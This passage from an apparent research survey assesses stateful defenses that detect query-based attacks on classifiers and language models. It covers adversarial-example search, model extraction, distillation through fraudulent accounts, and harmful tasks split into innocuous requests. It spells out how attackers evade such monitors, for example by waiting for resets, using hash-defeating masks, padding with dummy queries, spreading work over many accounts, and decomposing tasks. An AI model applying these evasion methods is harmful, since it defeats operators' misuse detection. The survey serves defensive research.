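| SurFree | 4 | 35 | 10 |

SurFree on CIFAR-10 takes only about four days, because it needs 167 queries and QPA detects it after about 45. The fastest attack takes 19 days on ImageNet and 10 days on the face images.

These estimates assume that the attack needs no more queries than it would without a defense, and that QPA takes as long to detect a resumed attack as a new one. The second assumption is doubtful for SurFree, whose later queries may resemble one another more than its first ones do. A more cautious attacker could avoid relying on that assumption by sending only 15 queries a day about each image, which should never trigger an alarm because QPA examines only groups of more than 15. At that rate, SurFree would take 12 days on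 CIFAR-10, and Square would take 24 on ImageNet.

Waiting also slows the attacker less than these figures suggest, because attacks on different images can run in parallel. If the images differ enough that the detector doesn't link their queries, a thousand attacks take no more days than one. The delay matters when an attacker needs a particular adversarial example soon, but it hardly limits how many they can produce over a month.

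Blacklight has the same weakness. According to Feng and colleagues, its designers estimated that waiting for daily resets would stretch the fastest successful attack to about three years. But in the tests by Li, Zhang and colleagues, Blacklight took about 10 queries to detect SurFree on CIFAR-10, which would make the wait about 16 days. That is still four times as long as for QPA, because a defense that waits for a group to form gives the attacker more free queries after each reset. (An attacker who uses OARS against Blacklight doesn't need to wait at all.)

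The operator could slow the attack by keeping the records longer. If QPA cleared them once a month, SurFree on CIFAR-10 would take more than three months instead of four days. Storage is manageable because a Blacklight fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, so 300 million queries a day would fill about 14 terabytes in a month. But the operator would also have to raise the link floor as the store grew, which is a harder problem because the attacker's queries could then match each other more closely without being linked.

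Lee and colleagues' defense has no daily reset, but it limits the number of groups it keeps and drops the one that has gone longest without a new query. In their tests, it kept at most 51 Bloom filters, which are compact records of the image segments it has received. If each group has its own filter, an attacker could push out a group by starting about 50 others, each with a pair of similar but harmless images. Doing this after every 14 attack queries would make the attack take about eight times as many queries. HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 would then need about 10,000 queries and cost $10 to $15, though nobody has tested this either.

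### Very short attacks

Some attacks finish before there is a sequence to analyze. Li, Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason Square succeeded 20% of the time and QEBA 18% against QPA on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, the highest success rate was 10%, for HopSkipJump.

Li, Zhang and colleagues may have underestimated how often attacks can evade QPA on larger images. Square never succeeded against QPA on ImageNet, but they used the version that limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation. The version that limits the change to each pixel value got past PIHA on 28% of ImageNet images, usually within a few queries, before QPA would have had a group of queries to examine.

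A more sensitive statistic would hardly help. To catch 90% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the sum test described earlier needs an average shift of 1.4 standard deviations per query if the attack lasts ten queries, and 3.1 if it lasts two. A shift that large makes each query so unusual that a per-query check would catch many of them anyway. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* also acknowledges that very short sessions may escape its detector.

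The operator can make the classifier itself harder to fool, so that fewer attacks succeed within two or three queries. One method is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. If this forces the attacker to send several hundred queries, it also gives the sequence-level defense enough queries to analyze.

The attack by Liu and colleagues falls between these cases. It makes at most 100 queries per image, which is enough for QPA to form a group but too few to fill GWAD's histogram. It also changes whole blocks of the image at a time, as Square does, so its angles may not have the narrow spread that GWAD detects. Liu and colleagues tested it only against Blacklight.

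### Gaps in the similarity measure

An attacker may not need to make the queries very different from one another if the defense's fast, approximate similarity check fails to match them. Lee and colleagues showed this with a simple mask against Blacklight. The attacker divides the image's row of pixel values into blocks as long as Blacklight's segments, picks one value at random in each block, and raises or lowers it by one full rounding step.

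On CIFAR-10, this changes one value in 20 by 50 brightness levels. Two copies of the same image with different random masks would share only about 5% of their segments, far too few for Blacklight to reject the second. The attacker has to know the segment length and the rounding step, but Lee and colleagues say trial and error can reveal both. Changes of half a rounding step still worked about 65% of the time.

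Measured by Euclidean distance, the mask changes the image more than the noise that OARS used for Boundary Attack in the same study. The change is about as large as that from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 11 brightness levels, compared with 4 for OARS. The mask's advantage is that the attacker doesn't have to search for a noise level that avoids detection.

This kind of gap seriously threatens defenses that group queries by similarity, because they cannot count links they fail to detect. QPA depends on its hashes, Lee and colleagues' second phase depends on the first, and the improved version of GWAD depends on its edge maps. The mask for Blacklight would probably not work unchanged against QPA on color images, where QPA uses PIHA's hashes. PIHA smooths the image first, which weakens each isolated change by spreading it over neighboring pixels. An attacker would need a disturbance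 that survives smoothing, such as a change in texture over larger areas.

The random rounding and segment selection in Lee and colleagues' own defense would make it harder to design such a mask in advance.

### Transfer attacks

The first premise does not hold for transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on their own *surrogate* model. The defense receives only the finished image, or a few images if the attacker tries several candidates.

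A good surrogate is hard to get. Lee and colleagues note that its training data must closely resemble the target's, and that imitating a model trained on a dataset as complex as ImageNet takes a lot of computing power. Liu and colleagues add that attacks guided by a surrogate become much less effective when the two models have different architectures or when the images come from a different source. Operators can also make these attacks less likely to work by training their models on adversarial examples from several other models.

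An attacker can improve the surrogate by training it on the target's answers. This may take many queries, but the queries can be ordinary, unrelated photographs, which would not form groups, produce narrow angles or show correlated answers, so the kinds of sequence-level defense described here would have little to detect.

Feng and colleagues treat transfer attacks as a separate problem with its own defenses, and Li, Zhang and colleagues exclude them by assuming that the attacker has no other information about the model. That is reasonable for comparing detectors, but their success rates describe only attackers who rely on queries. Attacks that combine transfer with queries are harder to exclude, because an attacker with a mediocre surrogate can use it to choose good directions and then send far fewer queries, as in the attack by Park, Miller and McLaughlin.

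### How hard researchers have tried

OARS is the strongest attack in most tests of sequence-level defenses, but Feng and colleagues designed it to get past a check on individual queries. They expected it to work against future defenses, as long as those defenses reveal which queries they reject. QPA does reveal this, but OARS still failed against it in about 96% of attempts.

Combining a few neighbors is not enough to produce that result. The malware defense averages over 11 neighbors, but OARS still beat it in 97% to 100% of attempts with five of the six attacks, and in 30% with Boundary Attack. An attacker can still find a stable limit when the defense uses such an average.

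The table compares how researchers have tested each defense that combines evidence from several queries.

| Defense | Attacks designed to evade detection | Outcome | Did any target the combined score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware defense | query blinding, OARS | OARS succeeded in 30% to 100% of attempts | No |
| 2019 detector | query blinding, switching accounts | switching succeeded in 98% to 100% | No |
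| QPA | query blinding, OARS | 0.3% and 4% success on average | No |
| GWAD | dilution, varied noise, OARS | heavy dilution evaded it | Partly |
| GWAD with screener | dilution, two attacks in alternation | over 99% detected | Partly |
| Two-phase defense | OARS, against the first phase only | no successes in 80 attempts | No |

GWAD has had the most relevant tests. Park and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew how the defense worked, and they chose dilution and varying noise to change the distribution of angles. But they designed each attack by hand and varied one setting at a time, rather than searching for the combination of noise, order and padding that the classifier would be least likely to flag. GWAD's most damaging failure was against the standard Square attack, which Ali and colleagues ran in 2026 without adapting it to GWAD.

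The QPA tests cover more attacks and images but a narrower range of strategies. Li, Zhang and colleagues used OARS with its default settings and report no experiments with an attacker who waits for resets or takes larger steps. Their figures for any single combination of attack and image set are also less certain, because zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

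The two-phase defense has been tested the least rigorously. OARS was tested only against the defense's similarity check, and no published attack is designed to make the model's answers look independent. Lee and colleagues argue that evading the first phase would require too much noise to be useful. That argument doesn't cover an attacker who lets the first phase group the queries and then shuffles them to pass the second.

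None of the published attacks on these defenses, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to optimize directly against QPA's group score, GWAD's classifier or the Ljung-Box test. Among the recent attacks, DazzlePatch targets AdvQDet, which uses the nearest match, and the attack by Liu and colleagues targets Blacklight.

The lack of such an attack is weak evidence that the defenses are secure. Blacklight also reported that its defense resisted every adaptive attack tested, but OARS defeated it a year later. QPA has gone unbroken for longer, but a defense that few services use may attract little attention from attackers.

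A direct test would not be difficult to set up because the code for QPA and GWAD is public. A researcher could run either defense locally and check its internal score after every query, which gives much more information than a rejection. For QPA, the attacker would minimize the queries needed to produce an adversarial example while keeping every group at 15 queries or fewer, or every similarity below the link floor. For GWAD, the attacker would choose the order and shape of the changes to keep the histogram close to that of ordinary images. Reporting the number of queries, days of waiting and perturbation size for each success would show how difficult evasion is, which the current success rates do not.

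## Whether the argument holds beyond image classifiers

Attackers also send long sequences of unremarkable queries to fool text and malware classifiers, to copy a model, or to get a language model's help with a harmful task one piece at a time. The argument has four premises: an attacker's queries depend on earlier ones, some of that dependence remains when each query stays under the detection threshold, ordinary traffic lacks it, and hiding it makes the attack harder. These premises hold better for some of these attacks than for others. In some attacks the queries barely resemble one another, so the defender has to look for a shared purpose rather than similarity.

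### Text and malware classifiers

An attacker trying to get spam past a text filter replaces words and watches how the filter's answer changes. Each query repeats most of the one before, so the queries depend on each other about as strongly as in attacks on image classifiers. *Proactive Detection of Query-based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* introduces Stateful Query Analysis, which looks for suspiciously similar sequences of queries. It detected more than 99.9% of these sequences in tests against several leading black-box attacks.

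Those attacks did not adapt to the defense, and Blacklight had a similar record before OARS. A preliminary text version of OARS by Feng and colleagues reportedly succeeded in 78% of attempts while changing about 20% of the words. Changes are harder to hide in text in one way, because the smallest possible change is usually a whole word and the attacker can't spread a faint disturbance over the entire input. Replacing one word in five may also alter the message's meaning.

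Similarity checks suit malware less well than images. The malware defense that OARS beat arranges a program's bytes in a grid and compares programs much as an image defense compares pictures. Rashid and Such argued in 2023 that similarity is a weaker clue for malware because attackers alter programs differently from images. Their defense, MalProtect, combines several indicators of an attack, and they reported that it cut the rate of successful evasion by more than 80%.

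### Copying an image classifier

In model extraction, or model stealing, the attacker collects a model's answers to many inputs and trains a copy on them. Some attackers start with a few real images and create new ones by moving each image a fixed step in a direction calculated from the unfinished copy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* points out that this produces highly similar queries, just as a search for an adversarial example does.

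Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed an early sequence-level test for this pattern. For each new query, PRADA finds the closest earlier query from the same client that the model put in the same class, and records the distance between them. (To save memory, it compares the query only with a selection of earlier ones that are reasonably far apart.) Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and checks whether the rest follow a normal curve, using the Shapiro-Wilk statistic

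$$W=\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ are the distances sorted by size, $\bar x$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from the values expected in a sorted normal sample. $W$ is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal curve. PRADA raises an alarm when $W$ falls below a threshold.

Distances between ordinary queries vary smoothly, while an attacker who always moves by the same step produces spikes at a few values. The shape of the whole distribution, which a nearest-match rule ignores, can therefore reveal the attack even when no single distance is unusually small.

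On a classifier for handwritten digits, PRADA caught all three attacks tested without a false alarm. It detected two of them within 30 queries of the switch from real images to artificial ones, and the third about 560 queries after a similar switch. PRADA did worse on traffic signs. With a threshold that caused no false alarms, it missed an attack whose larger steps happened to produce distances like those between ordinary queries. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries, but caused many false alarms on sequences of pictures taken while approaching a sign, where ordinary queries are related to one another, as they are in video.

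An attacker who knows the test can add dummy queries to fill the gaps in the distribution. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes 3 to 10 extra queries for each query in the original attack. For a 1,600-query attack on the digit classifier, the extra queries would cost between $5 and $21 at the prices quoted earlier. The true cost could be higher, because they calculated the distances the attacker would need but did not produce images with those distances, and several simple ways of making such images failed. Using more accounts is easier, because PRADA tests nothing until it has more than 100 distances. An attacker with 16 accounts could send 100 queries from each and complete the same attack without being tested.

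SEAT, a later defense, also works account by account. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes it as a similarity encoder trained on adversarial examples. SEAT uses the encoder to count pairs of similar queries and bans accounts that send too many. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* cites a result in which an attacker had to open as many as 65 accounts to steal one model protected by SEAT.

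Both defenses rely on the attacker building new queries from old ones, but an attacker can extract a model without doing this. KnockoffNets, an extraction attack, sends ordinary images from another collection and records the answers. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA is insensitive to this attack and to two others that use artificially generated data. The first premise, that queries depend on earlier ones, is therefore much weaker for model extraction than for adversarial examples.

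A defender can still check whether the queries as a set look like normal use. *FDINet* (2023) measures how far the features of a client's queries deviate from those of the model's training data, using batches of just 50 queries. It also compares these deviations between accounts to find those that are working together.

### Copying a language model

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, apply the same idea to language models. Their detector converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares a window of 1,500 queries with past ordinary traffic, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

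$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

The function $k$ gives the similarity of two embeddings, and the bars denote averages over pairs of different queries. The first term covers pairs within the new window, the second covers pairs within the ordinary sample, and the third covers pairs with one query from each. If both sets come from the same distribution, the expected result is zero. The operator sets the alarm threshold by comparing samples of ordinary traffic with one another, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

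The table shows how often the detector and three alternatives flagged a window as the attacker's share of the queries varied. The results are averages over 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones. Liu, Guo and Dong adapted the alternatives to use the same embeddings and windows.

| Method | False alarms | 5% attacker | 10% attacker | 25% attacker | All attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
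| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Before adaptation, the older defenses did even worse on text. PRADA flagged 51.6% of ordinary users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than guessing, and SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%, respectively. The patterns they detect in images do not separate attackers from ordinary users when the queries are medical questions or Wikipedia sentences.

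The new detector depends on accumulating evidence over many queries. On five of the pairings, when attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, it detected the attack in 1.2% of 100-query windows and 74.4% of 1,500-query windows. If attack queries make up a share $\rho$ of a window of $n$ queries, the expected value of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is $\rho^2$ times its value for a pure attack, while the random variation in ordinary windows shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The square-root law therefore applies here too, so an attacker who can hide 75 queries among 1,500 could hide only about 150 among 6,000 at the same level of risk.

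Liu, Guo and Dong also measured how much an attacker loses by blending in, which few studies of sequence-level detection have done. In one extraction attack on a movie-review classifier, they chose queries that looked more like ordinary traffic. This lowered detection from 84% to 70% when attack queries made up 5% of a window, but it also lowered the stolen copy's accuracy from 76% to 67%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. The detector still caught every window in which attack queries made up at least 10%. These results support the claim that hiding makes an attack less effective, though for only one task and two ways of choosing queries.

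The separation from ordinary traffic is less certain. A false-alarm rate of 0.3% would mean about one false alarm a year for a customer who fills one window a day, but the ordinary queries in each pairing mostly came from a single known task, such as classifying reviews. A legitimate customer who starts a new project would also shift the distribution. The method doesn't test whether earlier answers influence later queries, so it can't tell this customer from an attacker who asks about an unusual topic.

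The reference traffic must also be clean. When attack queries made up 5% of it, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 62.7%, and detection of an attacker sending 5% of queries fell from 59.7% to 0.3%. An attacker who was already active when the operator collected the reference sample would therefore be hard to find later.

### Distillation across thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers do this with their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy abilities without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs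 of Claude distillation*.

An attacker operating at that scale could easily obtain 65 accounts. Anthropic describes a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, less than half of the 1,500-query window in the tests above, and the unrelated requests would dilute the signal further. Pooling the accounts would give a detector far more evidence, if the defender could identify which ones belonged together.

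Anthropic's example prompt asks for careful data analysis, which any business customer might want. The evidence of an attack was that variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. These queries are linked by repetition of a task, which the attacker can't easily avoid because training a model to do a task well takes many examples of it. But the attacker doesn't need to choose each prompt based on the last answer, so a test for that kind of dependence could find nothing.

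Much of the evidence came from outside the prompts. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found synchronized traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. It used IP addresses, request metadata and other technical details to trace the campaigns to the companies. It detected MiniMax's campaign, the largest at over 13 million exchanges, before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic says it has built classifiers for such patterns and tools for identifying coordinated accounts, but it gives no detection or false positive rates. Aggregation can therefore expose a real campaign, but it is unclear how many campaigns go unnoticed.

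### Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

A user can also divide a harmful task into requests that a language model would answer for anyone. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who used a chatbot to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants also do.

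To estimate an image classifier's gradient, an attacker sends it many nearly identical images. Asking a language model almost the same question twice usually adds little, so an attacker who divides a task into several requests uses each one to get something new. The requests can therefore have little in common except their purpose, even if the attacker hasn't tried to disguise them.

That weakens several of the signals described earlier. A sum of surface similarities may stay small. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the pieces can arrive in any order, so a test of successive changes may find no pattern either. Rewording also interferes less with the attack than adding noise does, since a question can keep its meaning in different words. Honest users also ask the same questions for their own reasons. The defense therefore has to judge what a set of requests would achieve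 together.

#### Scoring one user's history

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how little a detector can learn from a single request. They built a set of biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refuse, and compared pieces of those questions with pieces of related questions that the models answer. They report the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, a standard safety classifier, scored 0.60 on the individual pieces. Training it on examples of the same attack raised its score to 0.76.

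They then scored each user's history with a defense that keeps the user's 30 most suspicious prompts and gives them together to a language model, which decides whether the user is harmful. With the trained Llama Guard as the judge, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a larger general model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The benefit of combining the prompts depended heavily on how well the judge could connect them.

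Keeping a user's most suspicious prompts in the buffer works better than keeping the latest ones, because harmless filler can't push them out. Filler still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier tested. One likely reason is that the buffer selects from more prompts as a user's history grows. If ordinary suspicion scores follow a normal curve, the 30 highest of 400 prompts average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the scores of a user who has sent only 30 prompts average around the mean itself. Long-standing users therefore look more suspicious simply because they have sent more prompts. Comparing each user with others who have sent a similar number would reduce this effect.

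#### Combining weak signals from many accounts

A history kept for each user doesn't help much if the attacker uses several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built for this case, with a structure that closely resembles QPA's. A language model first gives each request a suspicion score. The monitor then converts the request and its context into an embedding and assigns it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from all users, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. When the highest scores in a cluster add up to more than a set limit, a second language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they form an attack. The second model also reviews any single request with a high enough score.

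Unlike QPA's sum, which measures similarity, the sum here measures suspicion. Clustering only determines which requests to consider together, so a large group of harmless requests on one subject doesn't automatically get a high total.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid cybersecurity attacks among ordinary conversations with coding and web assistants. They counted an attack campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and counted an ordinary conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

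| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | one conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | one conversation at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

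Combining accounts helped in every comparison and caught attacks about 30% earlier. But the improvement is far smaller than QPA's improvement over Blacklight, and the false positive rates are high. At a rate of 1.47%, a service with a million ordinary conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them. The monitor's advantage also narrowed as ordinary traffic grew, and attacks are probably much rarer in practice than one conversation in 100.

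Six people with full access to the monitor's workings then attacked it for two months. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, which supports the second premise, that some dependence survives when each request looks harmless. The testers also found that differences in vocabulary could spread one campaign's requests across neighboring clusters, so the final version checks several related clusters for each request. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who carefully disguises the pieces can still hide some of the evidence.

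The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. People who attempt them tend to reuse variations of the same prompt, even after switching accounts. That makes jailbreaks more like attacks on image classifiers, because the user adjusts each failed attempt and tries again.

#### Learning to recognize a shared purpose

TwinGate, from Sun, Li and colleagues, uses no account information. They trained an encoder on thousands of harmful tasks, each with the pieces a model had divided it into. The training pulls all the pieces of a task toward the complete task, and so toward one another, even if they share no obvious subject. A second encoder, which measures ordinary similarity of meaning, first checks whether someone has already sent an equivalent request. If so, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision, which stops a popular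 question from looking like a coordinated attack. Returning a stored answer would do the same for a popular photograph.

TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful tasks while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of ordinary requests. A monitor that reviewed a fixed window of recent requests had a false positive rate above 10%. Of the simulated attacks that adapted to TwinGate, 18% succeeded. The test tasks were new to the encoder, but they came from the same collections as the training tasks, and the same three models had divided both sets. Unfamiliar kinds of misuse may therefore be harder to detect.

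Sun, Li and colleagues also tested how many earlier requests should match before TwinGate blocks a new one, keeping false positives below 0.2% throughout.

| Matches required | Harmful tasks interrupted | Average position of the first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

Blocking after a single match worked best, whereas for images the nearest-match rule was the weakness. An image attack takes hundreds or thousands of queries, but a divided task may have only a few pieces, so waiting for more evidence lets the attacker finish. Even when one match triggers a block, the attacker gets between one and two answers on average before the first block. TwinGate compares the new request with one earlier request at a time, so it isn't a sequence-level signal in the sense used here. It works because its encoder makes each comparison more informative.

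*Magnet* (2026) proposes tracking the capabilities that build up over several sessions, which comes closer to measuring the harm itself, but the service must still attribute those capabilities to the right person. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that a history of requests protects a service only if the service can link those requests to whoever combines the answers. Anthropic made that link partly through payment methods and request metadata, which a defense that reads only the prompts would not have.
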